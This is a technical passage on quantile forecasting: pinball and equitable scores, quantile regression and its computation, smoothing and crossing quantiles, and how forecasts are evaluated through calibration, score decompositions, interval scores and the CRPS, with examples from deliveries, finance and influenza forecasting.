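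Taggart and Loveday use elementary losses to show what such scores reward. Let G be the distribution of rainfall in the local climate. Under G, a constant forecast has an expected elementary loss of α(1 − G(θ)) if it is at or below θ, and (1 − α)G(θ) if it is above θ. These are equal only if α = G(θ), so an equitable elementary loss must have a level that matches its threshold. If 90% of days have at most 5 mm of rain, the level at 5 mm must be 0.9.

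A GPL loss adds up elementary losses that all have the same level α. SEEPS and many other equitable scores add up elementary losses whose level rises with the threshold θ and equals G(θ), where G is the local climatological distribution. For a forecaster with predictive distribution F, raising the report past θ changes the expected elementary loss by F(θ) − G(θ) instead of F(θ) − α. The expected loss falls where F is below G and rises where F is above G, so the best report is a point where F crosses G from below. If there are several such points, the weights determine which is best. The best report is like a Λ-quantile with G as Λ.

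Suppose a forecaster gives a 23% chance of more than 5 mm of rain. In a dry place where that much falls on only 4% of days, 23% is much higher than usual, and the score favours a forecast above 5 mm. In a wet place where it falls on 40% of days, 23% is lower than usual, and the score favours a forecast below 5 mm.

Taggart and Loveday imagine a band of showers crossing nine places. The forecaster's distribution is the same everywhere, with a 35% chance of no rain, a median of 2.5 mm and a mean of 2.9 mm. Only the climate differs, with rain on 10% of days in the driest place and 90% in the wettest. Under one equitable score, the best forecast falls from 11.6 mm in the driest place to 0 mm in the wettest. The forecast for the driest place is this high even though the forecaster sees only a 2.5% chance of more than 10 mm.

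SEEPS uses three categories (dry, light and heavy) and defines heavy rain relative to the local climate, but the best forecast still depends on how often it is dry locally. If the forecaster gives probabilities of 40% for dry, 50% for light and 10% for heavy, the best forecast is "dry" where 30% of days are dry, "light" where 50% are dry, and "heavy" where 80% are dry.

Supporters of equitable scores have argued that these scores discourage biased forecasts, and in particular that they stop forecasters from predicting near-normal conditions too often. Taggart and Loveday tested a version of this claim with simulated forecasters whose probabilities were correct. Forecasts of the mean varied less than the observations, as the supporters feared. But the best forecasts under an equitable score varied more than the observations, and their overall distribution matched the observed distribution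 less closely than the mean forecasts did.

A forecast that depends on the climate might be useful to someone who wants to know whether tomorrow will be unusually wet for the time of year. But a user who sees only "12 mm" on a map needs to know the local climate to interpret it, and a developer who tunes a weather model to a score that rewards such forecasts may end up with too much rain in deserts and too little in rainforests.

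A loss can depend on the climate without changing the target if the climate affects only the weights. For the median, Taggart and Loveday suggest |G(x) − G(y)|, which is a GPL loss with g = G, apart from a factor of 2. It gives the most weight to amounts of rain that are common locally and never exceeds 1, so a single flood can't dominate the average. They also suggest a score with the same three categories as SEEPS but with the level 1/2 at both boundaries. The best forecast is then the category that contains the median, which is "light" in all three climates for the probabilities above (40%, 50% and 10%).

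## Fitting a model with pinball loss

Pinball loss can be used both to score forecasts and to fit a formula that produces them. Quantile regression, which Bassett and Koenker introduced in 1978, chooses the formula's coefficients to minimize average pinball loss on past data.

Suppose a shop has records of five past deliveries and wants to predict the delivery time from the distance.

| Distance (km) | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 |
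|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time (days) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 20 |

The shop uses the formula a + b × d, where d is the distance in hundreds of kilometres, and chooses the a and b that minimize the pinball loss. If the true α-quantiles lie on a straight line, the fitted line estimates the α-quantile at each distance.

### Quantile regression as a linear program

A linear program minimizes a linear expression subject to linear equations and inequalities, and standard software solves it reliably. Pinball loss isn't linear because of its corner. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) gets around this by splitting each residual (the outcome minus the fitted value) into a positive part u and a negative part v. The problem is then to minimize

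the sum of α uᵢ + (1 − α) vᵢ over all observations,

subject to yᵢ = a + b dᵢ + uᵢ − vᵢ, with every uᵢ and vᵢ at least zero.

The equations allow u and v to both be positive for the same delivery, but this never happens in the best solution, because lowering both by one day would keep the equation true and reduce the total by α + (1 − α) = 1.

When a is the only parameter and α = 0.75, the solution is a = 6. The slowest delivery has u = 14, and the three fastest have v = 4, 3 and 2. The total loss is 0.75 × 14 + 0.25 × 9 = 12.75, and the average is 2.55, as before.

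#### Why the line passes through data points

At level 1/2, the best line for the shop's data is 1.5 × d. It passes exactly through the deliveries at 200 km and 400 km. There is always a best line that passes through at least two of the points.

If a line passes through only one point, we can pivot it around that point. Every other residual changes in proportion to the change in slope, so the total loss changes at a constant rate until the line reaches another point. In at least one direction the loss doesn't rise, so we can pivot that way until the line reaches a second point. It must reach one, because otherwise it would keep moving away from the data and the loss would rise. If the line passes through no point, we can first shift it up or down in the same way until it reaches one.

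With k coefficients, the same argument shows that some best-fitting formula fits k observations exactly, provided that none of the inputs is redundant. *Quantile calculus and censored regression* (2010) uses the more general fact that a linear program with a bounded solution has a solution at a corner. *Fair quantile regression* (2019) notes that the k exact fits give k equations for the k coefficients. In the delivery example, one could find the best line by trying the line through each of the ten pairs of points.

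#### Computing it

*Fast algorithms for the quantile regression process* (Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Melly, 2019) says that fitting a line by absolute errors is about 50 years older than least squares. Least squares became more common mostly because it was easier to compute. Carl Friedrich Gauss, who preferred squared errors, complained that Laplace's choice of absolute errors "violates continuity and hence resists analytic treatment". Linear programming made the method of absolute errors practical in the twentieth century.

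Large problems can still be slow, and a standard solver may run out of memory on a personal computer. *Smoothed Quantile Regression with Large-Scale Inference* (He, Pan and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a set of American share returns with about 2 million training observations and 920 inputs.

An observation that the line doesn't pass through affects the solution only by which side of the line it is on. If we can guess that side correctly for most observations, we can save time by merging those above the line into one artificial observation and those below into another. The program then solves a much smaller problem and checks the guesses afterwards. When a researcher fits many levels, the line for one level provides good guesses for the next. In simulations with 50,000 observations, 20 inputs and 99 levels, Chernozhukov and colleagues found this method about 30 times faster than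 the built-in routine in the statistics package Stata, with the same estimates.

### Training by gradient steps

A neural network's output isn't linear in its coefficients, so a linear program can't fit it. Programmers instead repeatedly take gradient steps, each of which changes every coefficient a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

For pinball loss, each observation contributes a slope of 1 − α if the outcome is below the forecast and −α if it is above. Suppose the shop keeps a single forecast for level 0.75 and updates it after every delivery with a step size of 0.4. It raises the forecast by 0.3 days when a parcel arrives later than forecast and lowers it by 0.1 days when one arrives earlier. These changes balance when three parcels arrive early for each one that arrives late, which is when the forecast is at the 0.75-quantile.

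The changes to the forecast don't get smaller as it approaches the quantile. With a fixed step size, the forecast keeps jumping around the right value, so the step size has to shrink during training. Atanane, Mkhadri and Oualkacha (2026), in *Sparse Convoluted Smooth Hybrid Quantile-Expectile Regression in High Dimensions*, note that such methods may converge slowly. Under squared error, the slope shrinks with the error, so the steps get smaller automatically.

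#### Outliers

The fixed slope also limits the influence of extreme outcomes. If the slowest delivery takes 200 days instead of 20, the best line at level 1/2 is still 1.5 × d. The least-squares line changes from −4.7 + 3.9d to −76.7 + 39.9d, which predicts a delivery time of about −37 days for a parcel travelling 100 km.

Five observations are too few to give a line this protection at level 0.75. The best line for the five deliveries is −2.5 + 4.5d, which passes through the first and last points. If the last delivery took 200 days, the best line would rise to 200 days at that point.

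The other limit, which Chernozhukov and colleagues warn about, is that quantile regression is robust to outliers in the outcome but not in the inputs. In a formula, the slope for each coefficient is the fixed number multiplied by that coefficient's input. If a clerk records a distance of 50,000 km instead of 500, that delivery contributes a hundred times as much to the slope for b as it should.

### Extreme levels and sparse data

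At level 0.99, an outcome above the forecast contributes a slope of −0.99 and one below it contributes only 0.01. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the few outcomes in the tail. For a single constant, the large-sample result that Chernozhukov and colleagues give implies a standard error of

√(α(1 − α)/n) / f(q),

where n is the number of observations and f(q) is the density at the quantile.

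Suppose delivery times exceed t days with probability e^(−t/5), so that their mean is 5 days, and the shop has 1,000 past deliveries.

| Level | True quantile (days) | Expected number above it | Standard error (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 500 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 11.5 | 100 | 0.47 |
| 0.99 | 23.0 | 10 | 1.57 |

With only 50 deliveries, the estimated 0.99-quantile would be the longest delay observed. The shop can't learn anything from pinball loss about longer delays.

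A formula with more coefficients needs more data. As a rule of thumb for inputs that vary continuously, Chernozhukov and colleagues suggest that the usual normal approximation works for levels at least 15k/n from 0 and 1, where k is the number of coefficients and n is the number of observations. The shop's line has two coefficients, so with 1,000 deliveries the rule covers levels from 0.03 to 0.97. For level 0.99 the shop would need 3,000 deliveries, or 30,000 with 20 coefficients.

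Data can also be sparse in some region of the inputs. If only 1% of parcels travel more than 1,000 km, a poor fit for those parcels usually raises the average loss only slightly. Leroux and colleagues address this by minimizing pinball loss only over the cases with the largest inputs. Under their assumptions, once the inputs are large enough, the quantile depends on the proportions between them but not on their overall size. A model that uses only those proportions can extrapolate to larger inputs than any in the data. They test the method on flows of the Danube, where forecasts matter most when the river is unusually high.

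Simpler remedies are to use a formula with fewer coefficients or to add a term to the loss that penalizes large coefficients. Both reduce noise but can introduce bias, because they may rule out the true quantiles.

### Quantiles that cross

Fitted quantile lines can cross, putting the estimate of a higher quantile below that of a lower one, which is impossible for true quantiles. The shop's line for the median is 1.5d and its line for the 0.75-quantile is −2.5 + 4.5d, where d is the distance in hundreds of kilometres. They cross at about 83 km. For a parcel travelling 50 km, the estimated median is 0.75 days and the estimated 0.75-quantile is −0.25 days.

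The lines cross because each fit uses only its own quantile level. Any two lines that aren't parallel cross somewhere, and here they cross just outside the range of the data. With noisy estimates or many levels, crossings also happen inside that range.

The easiest remedy is to sort the estimates. Ebrahim and colleagues do this with TimesFM-3, whose nine deciles sometimes cross. Sorting always lowers the total pinball loss. To see why, write each loss as (y − x)⁺ + (1 − α)(x − y), as we did for expected shortfall, and suppose the reports for levels α₁ < α₂ are x₁ > x₂. Swapping them doesn't change the sum of the first terms. It lowers the sum of the second terms by

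(x₁ − x₂)(α₂ − α₁),

whatever the outcome. For the parcel travelling 50 km, the reduction is 1 × 0.25 = 0.25. Sorting puts the estimates in the right order but doesn't make them good, since one of them is still negative.

The shop can also fit all levels together and add constraints to the linear program. For two lines, the constraints only need to require the right order at both ends of the range where the shop will use them. If the shop requires this from 0 to 500 km, the 0.75 line stays the same but the median line becomes −2.5 + 2.75d. Its prediction at 400 km rises from 6 days to 8.5. The constraint at 0 km, where the shop has no data, therefore changes the fit in the middle of its data.

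A neural network can be built so that its predicted quantiles never cross. Chen and Li train a network to output a central quantile and two gaps. They pass each gap through ln(1 + eᶻ), which is always positive, then add one result to the central quantile and subtract the other.

### Smoothing the corner

Many fast algorithms rely on the slope of the loss changing gradually. Rounding off the corners of the pinball loss achieves this, but it also changes which statistic minimizes the expected loss. The size of that change depends on the rounding method.

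#### Averaging over small shifts

He and colleagues study a method that replaces the loss at each error with its average over small random shifts of that error. If the shifts follow a logistic distribution of width h, the smoothed loss is

α(y − x) + h ln(1 + e^(−(y − x)/h)).

The slope of the smoothed loss rises gradually from −α to 1 − α as the report passes the outcome. The loss stays convex, unlike an earlier smoothed version Joel Horowitz proposed in 1998.

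Averaging over shifts of the error has the same effect on the expected loss as adding random noise to the outcome. The best report is therefore the α-quantile of the outcome *plus the noise*. If the noise is symmetric with standard deviation s and the density f is smooth near the true quantile q, the bias is about

−s² f′(q) / (2f(q)).

In an upper tail f is usually falling, so the bias is upwards. Halving the width divides it by four.

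He et al. show that the error of the fitted coefficients is of order √(k/n) + h². The first term comes from having limited data and the second from smoothing, so the width h should be smaller when there is more data. *High-Dimensional Quantile Regression* (2021) finds that the bias falls mainly on the constant term, so smoothing does little harm if a researcher only wants to know which inputs matter. According to *Smoothing quantile regressions* (2019), the smoothed and ordinary estimates have the same large-sample distribution under suitable conditions on the width.

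#### Huber-type losses

The second method weights the two sides of the Huber loss, described earlier, by α and 1 − α. *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (2023) attributes the method's popularity in reinforcement learning, where programs learn from rewards, to a finding that the corner in the pinball loss could limit neural networks' performance.

The best report x under this loss satisfies

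α × E(excess over x, capped at k) = (1 − α) × E(shortfall below x, capped at k),

where k is the error at which the straight lines begin. As *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* proves, x approaches the expectile as k grows and the quantile as k shrinks towards zero.

For small k, we can treat the density as constant near the quantile and solve the equation, which gives a bias of about k(1/2 − α). The bias therefore shrinks only in proportion to the width k. At α = 0.99, the best report is too low by almost k/2. At α = 1/2, this term is zero, so the bias shrinks faster than k.

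The table compares the two methods at level 0.75 for the distribution with a mean of 5 days, where the true quantile is 6.93 days. For the first method, the shifts are normally distributed and the width is their standard deviation.

| Width (days) | Bias from averaging over shifts | Bias from Huber-type loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.40 | −0.39 |
| 1 | +0.10 | −0.22 |
| 0.5 | +0.03 | −0.12 |

The 0.75-expectile of this distribution is about 7.3 days, which is above the quantile, though all three Huber-type reports are below the quantile. As k grows, the statistic moves from the quantile to the expectile, but it needn't stay between them.

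Smoothing doesn't always remove ties. *Q-learning for Quantile MDPs* (2024) gives the example of an outcome that is −1 or 1 with equal probability. At level 1/2 with k = 0.5, every report from −0.5 to 0.5 is equally good.

### Weighting by density for more even coverage

A model can have a low average pinball loss but the wrong coverage for some kinds of cases. Chen and Li changed the training loss to reduce this problem.

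The two couriers from earlier illustrate the change. Their densities just above the same 0.75-quantile are 0.2 and 0.02 per day, so reporting 7 days instead of 6 changes the coverage by 20 percentage points for the first courier and 2 for the second. The squared coverage error is therefore a hundred times as large for the first courier, but the excess pinball loss is only ten times as large. Multiplying the pinball loss by the density at the quantile makes the excess loss a hundred times as large too.

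The density is unknown, so Chen and Li estimate it from two neighbouring quantiles:

weight = 2δ / (quantile at α + δ, minus quantile at α − δ).

They use δ = 0.02 by default. The weight depends only on the inputs, not on the outcome, so the true quantile is still the best report in every case. When data is limited, the weight affects which inputs the fit prioritizes.

Chen and Li use this within conformal prediction, which adjusts prediction intervals on held-out data so that they contain the outcome with a chosen probability on average. They first train the three quantiles with ordinary pinball loss, then retrain the central one with the weights on new data, and finally correct the overall coverage with a third set of data.

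They tested the method on eight datasets with a target coverage of 90%, repeating each test 20 times. To measure how uneven the coverage was, they grouped similar cases and averaged the squared gap between each group's coverage and the target. With capped weights and some ordinary pinball loss mixed in, the new method had a lower average squared gap on all eight datasets than a comparable older method that used ordinary pinball loss alone. On the WEC dataset, it fell from 0.0030 to 0.0012, or from a typical gap of 5.5 percentage points to 3.5. On the Bike dataset, the improvement was small compared with the variation between repetitions. Training three quantiles without the weights gave about the same results as the older method, so the gains seem to come from the weights.

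The estimated weights can become very large when two neighbouring quantiles are almost equal. Without the cap and the mixing, the new method was slightly worse than the older one on one dataset.

### The upper edge of language-model performance

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates what score a language model can reach with a given amount of computation. Developers train a base model on a large amount of text and then refine it in many different ways, so models built with the same initial computation can have very different test scores. The paper estimates the 0.98-quantile of these scores because an average would describe typical refinement and the maximum could depend on a single odd result.

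They collected results on six tests for about 5,000 models and tested roughly 2,000 more. For each test, they fitted an S-shaped curve with four coefficients, relating score to the logarithm of the initial computation. The curve can't fall as computation increases, and it levels off at some maximum score. At 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, the fitted scores are 0.83 on a test of following instructions and 0.54 on a test of hard mathematics problems.

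Zhang and colleagues tested whether the curves held over time by fitting them to models from one period and checking them on models from the next. On four of the six tests, the share of new models at or below the curve stayed within two percentage points of 98%. In mathematics and, to a lesser extent, instruction following, too many new models exceeded the earliest curve. A more flexible curve was no more accurate on later models. The average coverage error was 2.2 percentage points for the S-shaped curve, 2.4 for the flexible one and 3.6 for a constant that did not depend on computation.

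The fit used the logistic smoothing described above, with a width of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. At a quantile level as high as 0.98, this smoothing could bias the fit upward. If every model with the same computation had the same score, the smoothed fit would lie almost 8 percentage points above that score (0.02 × ln(0.98/0.02) ≈ 0.078). Real scores are much more spread out, which reduces the bias. Zhang and colleagues also varied the width from 0.05 to 0.001 on two of the tests and found only mild effects on coverage and loss for later models.

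The curve describes the models that people have built and tested so far. A better refinement method could raise it without more initial computation.

### Forecasting systems that learn many quantiles at once

Several recent forecasting systems learn from a large collection of past series and then forecast new ones without further training. Many output quantiles, including at least seven of the twelve systems that *It's TIME* (2026) compares.

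Amazon's Chronos-2, which has 120 million coefficients, is one example of a model trained with pinball loss. The original report, *Chronos-2* (2025), gives the training loss as the sum of ordinary pinball losses over all quantile levels, averaged over the forecast steps, with no smoothing at the corner. *Multivariate Financial Forecasting using the Chronos Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) lists 21 levels, from 0.01 to 0.99.

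A sum of pinball losses is a suitable loss for fitting several quantiles, but the levels don't all influence it equally. For the delivery times with a mean of 5 days, the lowest possible expected loss is 1.73 at level 0.5 and only 0.23 at level 0.99. A model can therefore have a low total loss even if its extreme quantiles are poor.

In *Chronos-2*, Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2026) compared the Chronos-2 system with others on 100 forecasting tasks. They measured each system's average improvement over a forecast that repeats the value from the previous season. Chronos-2's improvement was 4.7 percentage points larger than the best competitor's on pinball loss and 5.2 points larger on absolute error. The comparison included TimesFM-2.5 but not the newer TimesFM-3. They checked the extreme quantiles separately, using intervals with nominal coverage of 90%, 95% and 98%. Among the systems that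 could produce such intervals, Chronos-2 came first in 23 of 24 comparisons.

*CITRAS-FM* (2026) describes a smaller system that learns only the nine deciles. It forecasts a block of time steps at once and, for longer forecasts, uses its own predictions as inputs for the next block. The widest interval the deciles give directly is from the 10th to the 90th percentile, so a 95% interval requires further assumptions about the tails.

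These systems must handle series on very different scales, from a few sales a day to millions of page views. The system in *Revisiting the Generic Transformer* (2026) predicts quantiles on a rescaled and compressed axis, then converts them back with the hyperbolic sine. Because this function is increasing, a converted quantile is still the same quantile on the original scale, whereas a converted mean would generally not be the mean.

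## Judging and comparing quantile forecasts

A model that has learned to predict quantiles still has to be judged on outcomes it hasn't seen. A sound comparison of two forecasters takes four steps:

1. Fix the quantile level and the loss before looking at the results.
2. Average the loss over the same cases for every forecaster.
3. Test whether the difference between the averages could be due to chance.
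4. Check calibration, meaning whether outcomes fall below the forecasts as often as they should.

The first step matters because an evaluator who tries several losses can often find one under which a preferred forecast scores best, as crossing Murphy diagrams show. The second matters because skipping the hardest weeks lowers a forecaster's average loss without improving the forecasts.

### Testing the difference

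In the delivery example at α = 0.75, suppose one forecaster always reports 4 days and another always reports 6. The first forecaster's loss is 0.5 lower than the second's if the parcel takes 2, 3 or 4 days, and 1.5 higher if it takes 6 or 20. On average the first forecaster's loss is 0.3 higher, but the difference varies from parcel to parcel with a standard deviation of 0.98.

The usual test comes from a 1995 paper by the economists Diebold and Mariano. It divides the average loss difference d by its standard error:

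DM = d / √(V/n),

where n is the number of cases and V measures how much the differences vary. If the forecasters have the same expected loss and n is large, DM roughly follows a standard normal distribution, so it lies outside ±1.96 only 5% of the time. With 25 independent deliveries, a typical value in the example is 0.3/(0.98/5) ≈ 1.5, which isn't enough to separate the forecasters. With 100 deliveries it is about 3.1.

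If the differences are independent, V is their variance. Otherwise it also includes their covariances over time:

V = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + …),

where γ₀ is the variance and γₖ is the covariance between differences k periods apart. *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (2026) points out that a persistent loss difference therefore counts as noisier evidence. Suppose the 100 parcels travelled in 20 lorries, and all five parcels in a lorry took equally long. There are then only 20 independent observations, and the typical value of DM falls from 3.1 to 1.4.

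Forecasts made several periods ahead create such dependence automatically. Someone who forecasts a year ahead every quarter will miss the same shock four times in a row. For forecasts h periods ahead, *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026) includes covariances up to h − 1 periods apart. It also uses a correction for small samples by Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold, which multiplies DM by

√((n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n) / n).

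This lowers DM by less than 2% with 208 observations and h = 4, but by 38% with 30 observations and h = 12.

The test needs a large sample, and its original form assumes that the mean and covariances of the loss differences stay constant over time. *Analyzing Uncertainty Quantification in Statistical and Deep Learning Models* (2025) notes that newer versions relax this assumption. A large enough sample is hard to get for extreme quantiles, because a few outcomes in the tail can determine the average. *Evaluating financial tail risk forecasts* (2025) therefore also tracks how often the test finds a significant difference in favour of the wrong forecaster.

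The test takes the loss as given, so it can't detect a mismatch like the one that let Penny beat Hannah.

### Why coverage is not enough

Coverage, the share of outcomes at or below the forecast, is easy to compute and should be close to α, but even a useless forecaster can achieve that.

Suppose the outcome is uniform between 0 and 100 and the evaluator wants the 0.9-quantile. One forecaster always reports 90. Another reports 100 nine times in ten and 0 otherwise, at random. Both cover 90% of outcomes. The expected pinball loss of a report x is

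0.9 (100 − x)²/200 + 0.1 x²/200,

which is 4.5 for a report of 90, 5 for 100 and 45 for 0. The random forecaster's expected loss is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 45 = 9.0, twice that of the forecaster who always reports 90.

Grouping the cases by report shows that the random forecaster is poorly calibrated, with coverage of 100% after a report of 100 and 0% after a report of 0. A forecast is auto-calibrated if each report is the α-quantile of the outcomes that follow that report. Allen, Burnello and Ziegel (2025), in *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts*, call ordinary coverage checks relatively weak because they ignore conditions such as which report was issued.

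Auto-calibration isn't enough either. The forecaster who always reports 90 is perfectly auto-calibrated but can't tell one case from another.

### Splitting the average loss into parts

An evaluator can measure both kinds of weakness by splitting the average loss:

average loss = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

- Uncertainty is the average loss of the best constant report, which is the α-quantile of all the outcomes. It is the same for every forecaster.
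- Miscalibration is the amount by which the average loss would fall if we replaced each report with the best value for the cases in which the forecaster gave it.
- Discrimination is the amount by which these recalibrated reports beat the best constant report.

Two more forecasters show how the parts work. Both know whether the outcome will fall in the lower or upper half of the range. One correctly reports 45 for the lower half and 95 for the upper, and the other cautiously reports 50 and 100.

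| Reports | Coverage | Average loss | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 90 | 90% | 4.50 | 0 | 0 | 4.50 |
| 100 or 0 at random | 90% | 9.00 | 4.50 | 0 | 4.50 |
| 45 or 95 | 90% | 2.25 | 0 | 2.25 | 4.50 |
| 50 or 100 | 100% | 2.50 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 4.50 |

The cautious forecaster is the only one with the wrong coverage but has a much lower loss than the one who always reports 90. Subtracting 5 from each of the cautious forecaster's reports would correct the coverage, but no adjustment could give the constant forecaster the missing information.

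Real forecasts rarely repeat the same number, so the evaluator has to fit a curve that predicts the outcome's quantile from the forecast. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* uses isotonic regression, which finds the nondecreasing curve with the lowest average loss. A plot of this curve is a reliability diagram, and the curve stays close to the diagonal when forecasts are well calibrated. *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (Dimitriadis and Puke, 2026) instead fits a straight line by quantile regression.

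With either method, miscalibration and discrimination can't be negative if the evaluator fits the curve with the same loss that the decomposition uses. The possible curves include the diagonal, which leaves the reports unchanged, and a horizontal line at the best constant, so the fitted curve does at least as well as both.

In small samples, isotonic regression can fit noise, which then counts as miscalibration. If all the reports differ and the outcomes happen to rise with them, the fitted curve passes through every outcome and the recalibrated loss is zero. A straight line is less prone to this because it is less flexible, but it misses nonlinear miscalibration.

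### Testing the parts separately

Evaluators have computed such decompositions for decades but had no good way to test whether two forecasters differ in one part. Dimitriadis and Puke provide tests of this for means and quantiles.

Their main result is that the estimated parts are approximately normal in large samples. Errors in fitting the line don't affect this approximation, because the line minimizes the average loss and a small error in it hardly changes that loss. The approximation fails if the true miscalibration or discrimination is zero, so for quantiles they then test the line directly. An intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 mean no miscalibration, and a slope of 0 means no discrimination. Evaluators don't know in advance which case applies, so the final test combines the two tests and is somewhat conservative.

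In simulations with 500 observations, the new tests detected differences in a single part more often than the Diebold–Mariano test did. This makes sense because noise in the other part also affects the total loss. All the tests had less power at extreme quantile levels.

#### Value at Risk

Dimitriadis and Puke applied the tests to forecasts of the 0.01-quantile of daily returns on S&P 500 futures, over 3,617 trading days from 2008 to the start of 2022. The table shows three of their five methods. Historical simulation reports the 0.01-quantile of the last 250 daily returns. GARCH estimates the current volatility from daily returns, and HAR estimates it from price movements within each day. The uncertainty is 5.579 for all three.

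| Method | Returns below the forecast | Average loss | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical simulation | 1.3% | 5.114 | 0.077 | 0.543 |
| GARCH | 1.8% | 4.089 | 0.148 | 1.638 |
| HAR | 2.3% | 4.018 | 0.270 | 1.831 |

Historical simulation had the best coverage, but its loss was significantly higher than that of the other two, whose losses did not differ significantly from each other. It draws on a whole year of returns, so it reacts slowly when a crisis begins.

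Bank regulators mostly check risk models by counting how often losses exceed the forecast. A test of auto-calibration rejected GARCH and HAR but not historical simulation (p = 0.321). Dimitriadis and Puke see this as a potentially serious flaw in regulation, since it may push banks towards the least informative model. However, historical simulation failed two stricter tests that look for runs of bad days. For forecasts at the 0.05 level, its coverage of 5.2% was the closest to the target of all five methods, but it failed the auto-calibration test.

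HAR's miscalibration is also the easier fault to fix. Recalibrating its forecasts with the fitted line would lower its average loss to 3.748 on these data, though the reduction would probably be smaller on new data.

#### Inflation surveys

The tests also help compare professional and consumer forecasts of American inflation, where earlier work found no clear winner. Dimitriadis and Puke used squared error and 154 quarters up to 2020. The overall difference was again not significant (p = 0.284), and calibration was similar, but the professionals discriminated significantly better (p = 0.037). For the consumers, the test could not rule out zero discrimination. The professionals' advantage is plausible, since they have more information, but a p-value of 0.037 is only moderate evidence when it comes from one of several tests on the same data.

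### Scoring intervals and whole distributions

An interval forecast is a pair of quantiles, so we can score it by adding their pinball losses. If the interval should leave out probability β, half on each side, then its lower end l is the quantile at level β/2 and its upper end u is the quantile at level 1 − β/2.

The pinball losses of the two ends, where (…)⁺ again replaces negative values with zero, are

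- lower end: (l − y)⁺ + (β/2)(y − l)
- upper end: (y − u)⁺ + (β/2)(u − y)

When we add them, y cancels in the last terms and leaves (β/2)(u − l). Multiplying the sum by 2/β gives the interval score:

(u − l) + (2/β)(l − y)⁺ + (2/β)(y − u)⁺.

The score is the length of the interval plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside it. In the delivery example, the central 50% interval runs from 3 to 6 days. A parcel that takes 4 days gives a score of 3, and one that takes 20 days, 14 days past the upper end, gives 3 + 4 × 14 = 59. The expected score is 15, which is 4 times the sum of the expected pinball losses of the two endpoints, 1.2 and 2.55.

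Robert Winkler proposed this score in 1972. Brehmer and Gneiting show that it is essentially the only consistent score for a central interval that treats both sides alike and does not change when we add the same number to both endpoints and the outcome.

Ziegel uses the score to compare six methods of predicting the use of a bike-sharing system in Washington. Each method's intervals contained between 88% and 90% of the 2,178 outcomes, but the average scores ranged from 0.79 to 3.30. Two of the neural networks had the same coverage (90%) and the same average interval length (0.59), but one scored 0.79 and the other 0.93, so the second network's misses must have been larger.

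#### Many levels at once

Public forecasting projects often ask for a median and several intervals. The weighted interval score adds half the absolute error of the median to β/2 times each interval score, as *Bayesian Stacking via Proper Scoring Rule Optimization using a Gibbs Posterior* (2025) describes. The β/2 weights cancel the factors of 2/β in the interval scores, so the total is the sum of the pinball losses at all the levels. The usual definition rescales this sum to twice the average pinball loss.

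With more and more evenly spaced levels, this approaches the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which is twice the integral of the pinball loss over all levels from 0 to 1. The CRPS is usually written as

∫ (1(y ≤ θ) − F(θ))² dθ.

Pinball loss adds up elementary losses over all thresholds θ, so we can show that the two are equal by integrating the elementary loss at each θ over α. The forecaster's α-quantile is above θ when α exceeds F(θ). If the outcome is at or below θ, the levels α above F(θ) each have an elementary loss of 1 − α, which integrates to (1 − F(θ))²/2. If the outcome is above θ, the levels below F(θ) each have an elementary loss of α, which integrates to F(θ)²/2. In each case, doubling the result gives the squared term in the formula.

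If a forecaster is certain of a single number, all the quantiles coincide and the CRPS equals the absolute error. An evaluator can therefore use the CRPS to compare a point forecast with a full distribution.

### Flu forecasts in the United States

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) run FluSight, a public project that collects weekly forecasts of influenza hospital admissions. According to *Data-driven forecasting of Flu, RSV, and COVID-19 related outcomes*, teams in the 2024–25 season submitted 23 quantiles, from level 0.01 to 0.99, for 53 regions, and 38 models had enough forecasts to be evaluated.

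The CDC combines the submissions by taking their median at each quantile level. In *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026) tested whether giving more weight to recently successful models would have worked better. Their six weighted combinations used either means or medians, with weights based on the last 2, 4 or 6 weeks of scores.

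The national and state forecasts were combined separately because fewer models submitted forecasts for the states. Each weighted interval score in the table is divided by the plain median's score, so a value below 1 means a better score than the plain median's. The baseline repeats last week's number with added uncertainty.

| Forecasts | Baseline | Best of the six | Weighted median, 6 weeks | Coverage of the plain median's 95% intervals |
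|---|---|---|---|---|
| National, 2022–23 | 1.43 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 80.8% |
| National, 2023–24 | 1.36 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 90.7% |
| National, 2024–25 | 1.78 | 0.80 | 1.08 | 91.7% |
| States, 2022–23 | 1.37 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 81.2% |
| States, 2023–24 | 1.35 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 92.1% |
| States, 2024–25 | 1.66 | 0.96 | 1.01 | 91.4% |

The plain median clearly beat the baseline every time. The best of the six weighted combinations did better still, but nobody could have known in advance which one that would be. For example, the weighted median over 6 weeks helped in two seasons and hurt in the third. Frutos and colleagues suggest that the plain median may remain the safer choice for now.

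Coverage would have been a poor guide to the scores. In the national forecasts for 2022–23, the 95% intervals of the weighted mean and weighted median over 4 weeks both contained 78.8% of outcomes, but the mean scored 9,145 and the median 2,502. In 2024–25, the 50% intervals of the combination with the best national score contained 76% of outcomes.

The method of averaging can also change the ranking. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026) describes Influpaint, a model that ranked first of 36 in 2024–25 on the average score but 11th on the relative score. Models could miss up to 30% of the weeks and still be ranked, so part of the gap may come from averaging different models' scores over different cases.

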